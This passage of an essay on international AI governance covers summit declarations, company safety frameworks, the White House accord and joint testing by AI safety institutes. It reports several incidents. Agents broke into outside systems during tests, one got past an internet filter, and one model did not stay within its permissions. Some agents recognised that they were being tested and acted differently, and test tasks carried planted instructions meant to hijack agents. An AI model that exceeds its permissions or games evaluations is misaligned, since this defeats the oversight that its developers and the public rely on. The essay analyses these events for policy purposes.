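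The dead zone is a stronger objection to limits on weapons than to limits on frontier AI. It applies most directly to rules that permit civilian AI and forbid military AI, so it is a serious problem for a ban on autonomous weapons, the treaty that Tegmark and Russell wanted when they wrote their books. A ceiling on the computation used in training would cover both civilian and military AI, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart and could start by counting chips. Secrecy would still be a problem at military data centres, and wherever the rules required inspectors to read a developer's code.

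Vaynman and Volpe also take DeepSeek's progress as a sign that AI lacks the choke points that make other technologies controllable. But DeepSeek made that progress under American export controls, so it is weak evidence about treaties. China's government had good reason to help its companies get around the American restrictions. Under a treaty it might still cheat, but it would have agreed to the limit and would be opening its own sites to inspection.

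In the R Street Institute's 2023 study *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Adam Thierer objected to global control of AI on political grounds. He called it "both unwise and unlikely to work", since no major power would restrict itself while its adversaries kept building. He argued that enforcing a ban could also start a war, replacing one existential risk with another. He accepted that treaties could help against some malicious uses, but otherwise preferred constant communication, informal norms and an America at least as capable as its adversaries.

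His point about tied hands is a good objection to a pause by one country, but a treaty is meant to bind every country at once. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China risks little by saying so while the United States refuses, and its position may not survive a detailed negotiation. Still, an American official who predicts that the great powers will never agree is partly predicting what his own government will do.

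### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead of global limits. A small group of leading states and companies would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips and isolated networks, and require them to produce understandable explanations for their decisions. Auditors would check for these features. Allies would have to adopt the same standards to receive military AI from members.

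Their precedent for creating such a difference is the rocket. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while the launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to distinguish, although nobody had planned it for arms control.

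They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells at a higher price. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also cover some compliance costs, as customs agencies do in the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep conflict diamonds off the market.

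The proposal depends on three demanding conditions: reaching AGI first must not give any state an overwhelming advantage, any secret lead must be short and worth little, and the rules must not force companies to reveal damaging secrets. If superintelligence is as decisive as Trump's talk of winning implies, states would have too much to gain from cheating and the cartel would fall apart. The cartel would also allow a civilian laboratory to build a superintelligence, as long as the laboratory did not put it in a weapon. It might make an arms race more stable, but it was not designed to prevent the loss of control that Tegmark, Russell and Ord feared.

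### An authority with no rival

The argument about power would still apply even if AI were dangerous and verification worked perfectly. Kratsios gave a brief version of it in India in February 2026, saying that AI cannot bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*).

A fuller version of the case against global limits starts with the agency that would track chips, grant exemptions and punish those who refused to comply. Whoever controlled it could exempt friends and refuse rivals. People can leave a badly governed country or see that its neighbours' rules work better, but neither would be possible if a bad rule applied everywhere. Tegmark's "1984" scenario is the extreme case. Given Ord's idea of a permanently failed world, someone worried about existential risk might fear a global regulator as well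 as a rogue machine.

The agency could do harm without becoming a tyranny. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that rules for responsible AI could entrench the companies that already lead, and the cartel they propose would hold outsiders to stricter rules than its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they use as a model, barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, when it granted the country a disputed exemption. Countries with no frontier laboratory have some reason to expect similar treatment from a club of AI powers.

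Giving an agency less power can reduce this danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends inspectors and reports what they find, but it has no troops, and governments decide how to respond. An agency that can only report might give careful countries the assurance they need in the middling-danger example, but it could not impose the penalty needed in the small-danger example.

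The joint laboratory proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have the only legal copies of some very capable systems. Whoever captured it would therefore gain far more than by capturing a body that only enforced a ceiling, which would have no advanced AI of its own.

Leaving AI to national governments does not remove the risk of concentrated power, because a race can also end with one winner. Mueller considers the possibility that a state might gain a monopoly on the technology, and Altman and Amodei warned the Security Council against letting anyone dominate it alone. People who fear concentrated power above all else have reason to oppose both a world laboratory and a race that a single company or government might win. They could consistently support a common limit that left several independent developers operating.

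### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the American government offered its own alternative to global rules. Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its text, which describes four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
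2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the document says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

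Trump called the accord "morally binding". A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on business deals, criticizes it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. American law requires the committee's agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the negotiator applies the same tests to the accord. The companies state that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, but a government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken them. The companies use the word "will" only when they promise to meet. The negotiator also finds the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023, and sees nothing in it that changes the companies' commercial incentives.

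The text has one firmer phrase, that the companies "are committed to doing this", but it gives nobody a way to enforce that commitment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord includes no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. Each company could therefore choose its own evaluator and standard of success. Outside audits would still be better than companies assessing themselves, especially if Congress later made the audits compulsory.

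An executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. This could complicate later negotiations, because a treaty prohibiting superintelligence might then appear to prohibit ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

The accord is a voluntary commitment within one country. It might reduce the pressure on American companies to cut corners if each believed that the others were carrying out the checks. But each company's auditors report to its own board, so competitors may learn only what the company chooses to tell them at their meetings. No Chinese developer signed, and the accord gives Beijing no way to check what the American companies are doing.

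## Do summit declarations change what companies and states do?

Sixteen AI companies, one of them Chinese, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to set limits on the risks they would accept and not to build any system they could not keep within those limits. The summit, held more than two years before the White House accord, was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and will continue in Geneva in June 2027. Governments also made promises at these summits, but most were weaker.

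Comparing promises with later conduct is not enough to show that a summit made a difference. A company may promise something it already planned to do, or it may stop work because of an accident and only then remember its promise. The order of events helps distinguish these possibilities.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They mentioned misuse and loss of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

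The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration set no limit on what anyone could build, and the next summit was the only commitment with a date. Each country could classify risks in its own way. The declaration encouraged developers to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities but did not require it.

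On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and developers could work together on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western developers as participants. China was not in this group.

The summit may have influenced companies before it opened. The British government told Parliament that it had spent the preceding months encouraging leading developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. The government's encouragement may have hurried them, though both companies already employed people who worked on catastrophic risks.

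### Seoul, May 2024

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The full texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same leaders' group had discussed testing at Bletchley. China had signed the general declaration at Bletchley, but it signed neither Seoul text. It attended the ministers' meeting without joining their agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

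The ministers were more precise about the dangers than the Bletchley governments had been. They worried that a system might help terrorists and other private groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Two months earlier, the scientists at the Beijing dialogue had proposed red lines against similar dangers. The ministers did not forbid any of them, but planned to work out the point at which such a risk would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris.

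The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' agreement as the first between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. Read strictly, the agreement committed them only to try to write proposals for possible consideration.

The agenda also began to widen in Seoul. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers' statement had a section on each, with paragraphs on start-ups, energy-saving chips and education.

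### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs behind the final statement, while the Law Gazette counts 60 national governments, including China's, plus the EU and the African Union. The signatories pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' promises from Seoul, but the statement contained no risk thresholds, and its priorities were access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and cooperation.

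Britain and the United States refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesman said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, DW reported. The Americans gave no formal explanation. CSIS reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, and Vance's speech showed how little they wanted regulation. By the end of the day several other countries from the Bletchley process had also declined to sign, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

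RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have refused to sign the statement to defend what the Bletchley summit had started. This is plausible, because Britain kept funding its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Britain was therefore doing more about frontier risk than most of the countries that signed, so a list of signatories is a poor guide to which governments took the danger seriously.

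### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit's declaration attracted far more support. Early counts ranged from 86 countries and two international organisations (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026) to 89 countries and the EU (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine.

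The governments made very few firm commitments. They took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers, all voluntary. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

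Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian firms also signed two new pledges, to track how people adopt AI and to make it work better across languages and cultures, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Both pledges could be useful to a country where few people speak English, but they are unrelated to the promise each of the five named companies had made in Seoul to refuse to build a dangerous system.

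### From catastrophe to adoption

The change of subject is easy to see in the official texts.

| Text | Gravest danger mentioned | Main plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional | Study the risks together and develop national policies |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; systems that evade human oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk |
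| Paris, 2025 | Threats to the integrity of information | Widen access and make AI sustainable |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Unspecified "security aspects" | Spread AI through voluntary projects |

The Bletchley declaration uses the word "risk" more than a dozen times. The New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety", but it uses "voluntary" ten times, a word absent from the Bletchley text. The Bletchley declaration was no more legally binding, so the governments in New Delhi were mainly reassuring each other that they had no obligation to act.

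Part of the explanation is that most of the 90 countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer, and many of them more immediately need AI that they can afford and that works in their languages. It was reasonable for them to discuss that. But the countries with frontier developers signed the same text, and they had stopped using the summits to discuss catastrophic risk while AI systems were becoming much more capable.

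A declaration's wording matters less than what people do afterwards. The best place to look for an effect is the promise companies made at the Seoul summit.

### A limit that each company sets for itself

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu were among the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. Each company undertook to do eight things:

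1. Assess the risks of its frontier systems before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close each system comes.
3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased models from theft.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a system reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the system at all.
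5. Keep improving its methods of assessing and reducing risk.
6. Give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry this out.
7. Tell the public how it is doing so, and tell governments more when the details are too sensitive to publish.
8. Explain what part outsiders play in checking its work.

The companies also had to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. The British government later added more names to the list, most recently on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

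The fourth undertaking is the closest any summit has come to limiting development. Unlike a test at the point of sale, it covers building a system as well as selling it. It is still only a voluntary commitment on the five-level scale.

The text also gives a company several ways out. The company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The commitments apply only to systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a firm slightly behind the leaders can argue that they don't cover its models. The companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" may also evolve, if the companies explain the changes publicly. The promise not to build is in paragraph IV, so a company could present dropping it as an evolution of its approach.

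Separate thresholds can also give a company a reason to loosen its own, or to make it depend on what its rivals do, if it expects them to carry on after it stops. In the middling-danger example from the first section, suppose A and B are building the same kind of system, but A has a strict threshold and B a lax one. If A reaches its threshold and stops while B carries on, A gets −0.5 points and B gets 2.5. A would have got 0 by carrying on too. With a common threshold, both would have promised to stop at the same point, and A would at least know what to look for in B's conduct.

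### Who published a framework, and when

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published their safety policies before the Seoul summit opened, so the summit cannot have caused those. Google DeepMind's came out only days earlier. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared the three in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy set conditions under which the company would halt development and deployment if it could not reduce the risks enough.

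Other companies acted as the deadline approached. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks in the first half of February 2025, shortly before or during the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. This timing is the clearest sign that a summit promise changed what companies did, because companies that had gone years without such a document are unlikely to have produced one in the same fortnight by chance.

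*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the sixteen original signatories, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. Mistral AI and Zhipu were not among the twelve. The companies that missed the deadline, including Zhipu, the only Chinese original signatory, faced no consequences.

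The frameworks were poor by the standards of older dangerous industries. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in those industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate, and most had not said which capabilities would make them pause development. The Seoul commitments covered both subjects. The scores do not prove how careful a company is in practice, but outsiders cannot hold it to a threshold that it has not written down.

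Tegmark's Future of Life Institute reached a similar verdict in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of human-level AI. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it was unlikely to grade leniently, but readers can check its complaint about missing plans against the companies' own documents.

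The promise of transparency led to at least one public dispute. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, as *Time* reported. Google said it was keeping them. The parliamentarians had no penalty to threaten. They could have complained without the commitments, but the commitments gave them a promise to quote.

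The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers in Paris stressed the benefits of AI, and it asked what would become of the Seoul goals. The frameworks were due at the Paris summit but received little attention there. Governments had asked for the frameworks but did not assess them, which left that work to non-profits with no power over the companies.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version dropped that pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026, three days after governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

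Anthropic's change is good evidence that a voluntary promise may not survive close competition, which is when the world would most need it. The change gives little reason to think the company had stopped believing in the danger, because the example of strict and lax thresholds would lead us to expect the same change from a company that still believed in it.

The change is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the Seoul promise. The signatories said they would not develop a system whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, with no exception for when a rival was close behind. Anthropic could cite the clause about evolving approaches, and it made the change publicly. No government is known to have treated the new policy as a breach.

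### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, OpenAI did pause some of its work. In July 2026 its agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, during what should have been an isolated test. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach "Critical", the top level for cyberattack ability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

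On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August.

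On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

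The incidents explain these pauses better than the promises do. The companies paused afterwards and addressed faults that the incidents had exposed, such as weak isolation of agents during tests. Anthropic's case is particularly strong evidence, because the company paused some training half a year after giving up its pledge to pause.

The case for the frameworks is stronger with OpenAI. The company had defined a Critical level before it built Astra, so staff had an agreed reason to tighten the controls when the model approached that level. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it and began releasing the model two days later, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This is compatible with the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to release a system if its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold, although OpenAI itself decided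 that its safeguards were sufficient.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what the signatories promised in Seoul. The company tested the system, did not like the result and withheld it. But it did so a few days after an agent had escaped, while the press was watching, so nobody can tell what it would have done in other circumstances. Accidents and frameworks may also have worked together, since a company can act on an alarming test result more easily if it already has a procedure, and people find the procedure easier to follow soon after an accident.

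Ord worried that governments might get no clear warning before AI became very dangerous. Companies got several in the summer of 2026 and, encouragingly, reacted within weeks. But none of the pauses depended on a rival pausing too, and the known ones in August lasted only weeks. A company can risk a short delay without any assurance about its competitors, but it might fall behind them if it stopped for a year.

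### The thresholds that governments did not set

After the ministers' promise in Seoul, governments hoped to have proposals for common thresholds for severe risk from frontier AI before the Paris summit. Companies were supposed to set their own thresholds by then, with advice from governments, according to a UK government press release. The Paris summit's statement contained no proposals for common thresholds, and the New Delhi declaration did not return to the subject. As of late November 2026, governments are not known to have agreed on a threshold.

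Defining thresholds was a hard task for the ministers. A threshold could be a capability that testers can examine directly, such as being able to guide an untrained person through making a virus. It could also be a level of risk, as in the rules for nuclear reactors, but nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. The ministers mentioned capabilities, safeguards, uses and several other factors but didn't choose among them. Any choice would have affected some countries' companies more than others.

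Interest in severe risk revived after the incidents of 2026. On 9 November, President Macron of France gathered governments and companies online to support a new text, the Paris Call for AI Security. The companies agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models, and evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A public directory would contain the non-sensitive results. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies that took part. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, which is hard to combine with a common threshold.

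By a UN summit in Barbados later that month, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron told the meeting that companies should have to accept the call's principles before gaining access to markets. This is so far only his suggestion, but if enough countries adopted the condition, it would add the penalty that has been missing since Seoul.

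### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and nobody has yet signed or refused to sign anything for it. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making sure its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost of the event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

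The official plans bring safety back as one aim among several. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss want to set up stable processes for international dialogue. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, promised in *From New Delhi to Geneva* to build on all four earlier summits and bring existing networks together. More orderly talks would be useful, particularly if officials tracked promises from one host to the next. Each new host has so far been free to change the summit's focus, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

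Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion for a more ambitious summit, and that the government recommends accepting it. He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, common standards, and independent testing, because manufacturers still largely test their own models. He wants to follow the example of Basel, where central banks and supervisors negotiate rules for the world's most important banks.

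The comparison with the Basel banking rules supports the gradual view, because those rules have no legal force until the members who agreed on them put them into national law. National supervisors can then enforce them, and banks that ignore them can lose their licences. But the rules took hold because members' supervisors already had power over banks, and most governments have no comparable power over frontier AI developers.

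### What would count as evidence

Summit promises have worked best when a named company had to do something specific and easy by a fixed date. The promise to publish a framework met all these conditions. The promise of shared thresholds had a date, but no single ministry was responsible for it, and any serious version would have placed a heavy burden on someone. Named companies also promised not to build a dangerous system, but keeping that promise could require them to give up a great deal, and Anthropic weakened its own version before it had been fully tested.

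Sceptics can argue that even the frameworks were paperwork. Defenders can reply that OpenAI's Critical level affected who could use Astra, and that other companies would have had no levels to consult if they had not written frameworks for the Paris summit. How much credit the summits deserve depends on what the companies would have done without them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already begun work on their frameworks, so the summits probably made the most difference to the companies that followed.

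Better evidence would come from a case without an accident, in which a company's model reached a threshold the company had published well in advance and the company stopped, citing the threshold, even though a rival was close behind. Dated versions of the company's framework would show whether it had raised the threshold just before the model reached it, in which case the threshold had not restrained the company. For governments, the equivalent would be a law, a budget or a refused licence that officials could trace to a summit decision.

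Outsiders cannot collect most of this evidence today, because companies choose what to disclose about unreleased systems. Governments could ask for it in Geneva without negotiating a treaty. Each signatory would report its thresholds, every change it has made to them since Seoul, which of its systems came close to them, and what it did in response. The directory planned under the Paris Call could hold these reports, which would make it easy to see which companies had sent none.

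## Do shared tests and shared science lead to common rules?

Some governments have AI safety institutes that test advanced AI models before the public can use them, though usually only by invitation. Ten of these institutes have worked together in an international network since 2024. A separate scientific report gives governments a common summary of the evidence. Supporters of a gradual approach hope that countries that measure the same dangers in the same way will eventually agree to limit them.

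### How an institute tests a model

A typical test has six steps, many of which appear in guidance that the network completed in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute summarises this guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

1. **Access.** The developer agrees to let the institute use the model, often before release. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI made such agreements with the American and British institutes, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.
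2. **Objective.** Staff decide what they want to know and who will use the answer. The French institute suggests starting with quick tests, to learn whether a longer investigation is worthwhile.
3. **Elicitation.** Staff give the model good instructions and suitable tools, because a low score may only mean that they set up the test badly.
4. **Testing.** They run the tasks and keep detailed logs, so that others can compare the results.
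5. **Scoring.** People, fixed rules or a second AI model judge what the first one did.
6. **Reporting.** The institute tells the developer what it found and may publish part of it. The Canadian institute favours openness but would hold back dangerous details, such as ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

Most institutes have no legal power at any of these steps. A company can refuse access or release a model that did badly in tests, and other countries can ignore the findings. The main exception is the European Commission's AI Office, because EU law lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and, in serious cases, order it off the EU market. The Commission cannot stop anyone from training or selling the model elsewhere.

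Britain's voluntary access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute, and that the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had it. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

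By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident the testing would continue, but he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

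Britain's larger budget did not protect it. In 2025 its institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American centre gets $10 million a year, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, so the British institute has had more than eight times as much. The same article reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, but it comes from a news aggregator and needs confirmation. Still, the companies are in the United States, and the American government can decide who sees their models.

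### The network and its change of name

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed its founding statement and seemed likely to join, but Kenya took the last spot, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not a member, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

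The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They presented the results of a first joint test and a joint statement on assessing risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) described the aim as a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety.

Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Head Topics reports that the centre has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and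 Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a new focus on the science of measurement.

The new names are only weak evidence that priorities changed, and the British institute went on testing for dangerous capabilities. However, the United States did become less involved. It is not among the participants named in the network's second and third joint tests. In February 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, said the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

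In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and presented their first guide to good practice. It helps independent testers choose suitable tests and compare results, and the members plan to cover AI agents next. The guide deals with how to measure an ability, but to set a limit, governments would also have to decide how much of that ability to allow.

### A joint test in nine languages

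The network's second joint test examined whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes detailed studies of nine languages besides English, among them Cantonese, Malay and Telugu. The third test was harder because it involved agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' work, in which Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information and Britain led a separate part on cyberattacks.

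For the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Farsi, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap. For example, a file the agent opened might contain a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or one of the posts it was asked to publish might reveal a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money could move.

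Singapore ran the tests on two models. Model A, the larger one, passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across the languages. Model B averaged 23 per cent. In the second exercise, where models only answered questions, some pass rates had reached 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that safeguards built for conversation work less well once a model can act.

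The scores do not measure how often the agents did harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using a tool incorrectly. Agents could not complete about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English. A ban on models below a certain pass rate would therefore cover clumsy systems as well as dangerous ones.

Two other AI models acted as judges, and people checked their work. One judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case they failed to identify a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Countries would have to settle many such questions before they could enforce a common standard,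 and the exercise was useful partly because it raised them early.

Some agents also seemed to realise they were in a test. One invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. There were at least seven cases like this in English. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

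Nobody could have used the results to stop a release, because Seah and colleagues do not name the models and say they were mainly concerned with methods, not scores. The participants also had unequal roles. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and translated others into Kiswahili, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that it ran any model. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. This is an efficient way to share a small project, but it would be a problem for a binding limit, because countries that could not repeat a test would have to trust those that could.

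### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says. The British institute provides the secretariat.

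The 2026 edition concludes that general-purpose AI is still improving quickly, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, but remains unreliable at some simple tasks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons. The report also finds that models have become better at telling tests from real use, the problem that appeared in the third joint exercise. It says governments may choose useless rules if they act before the evidence is clear, but may leave people unprotected if they wait.

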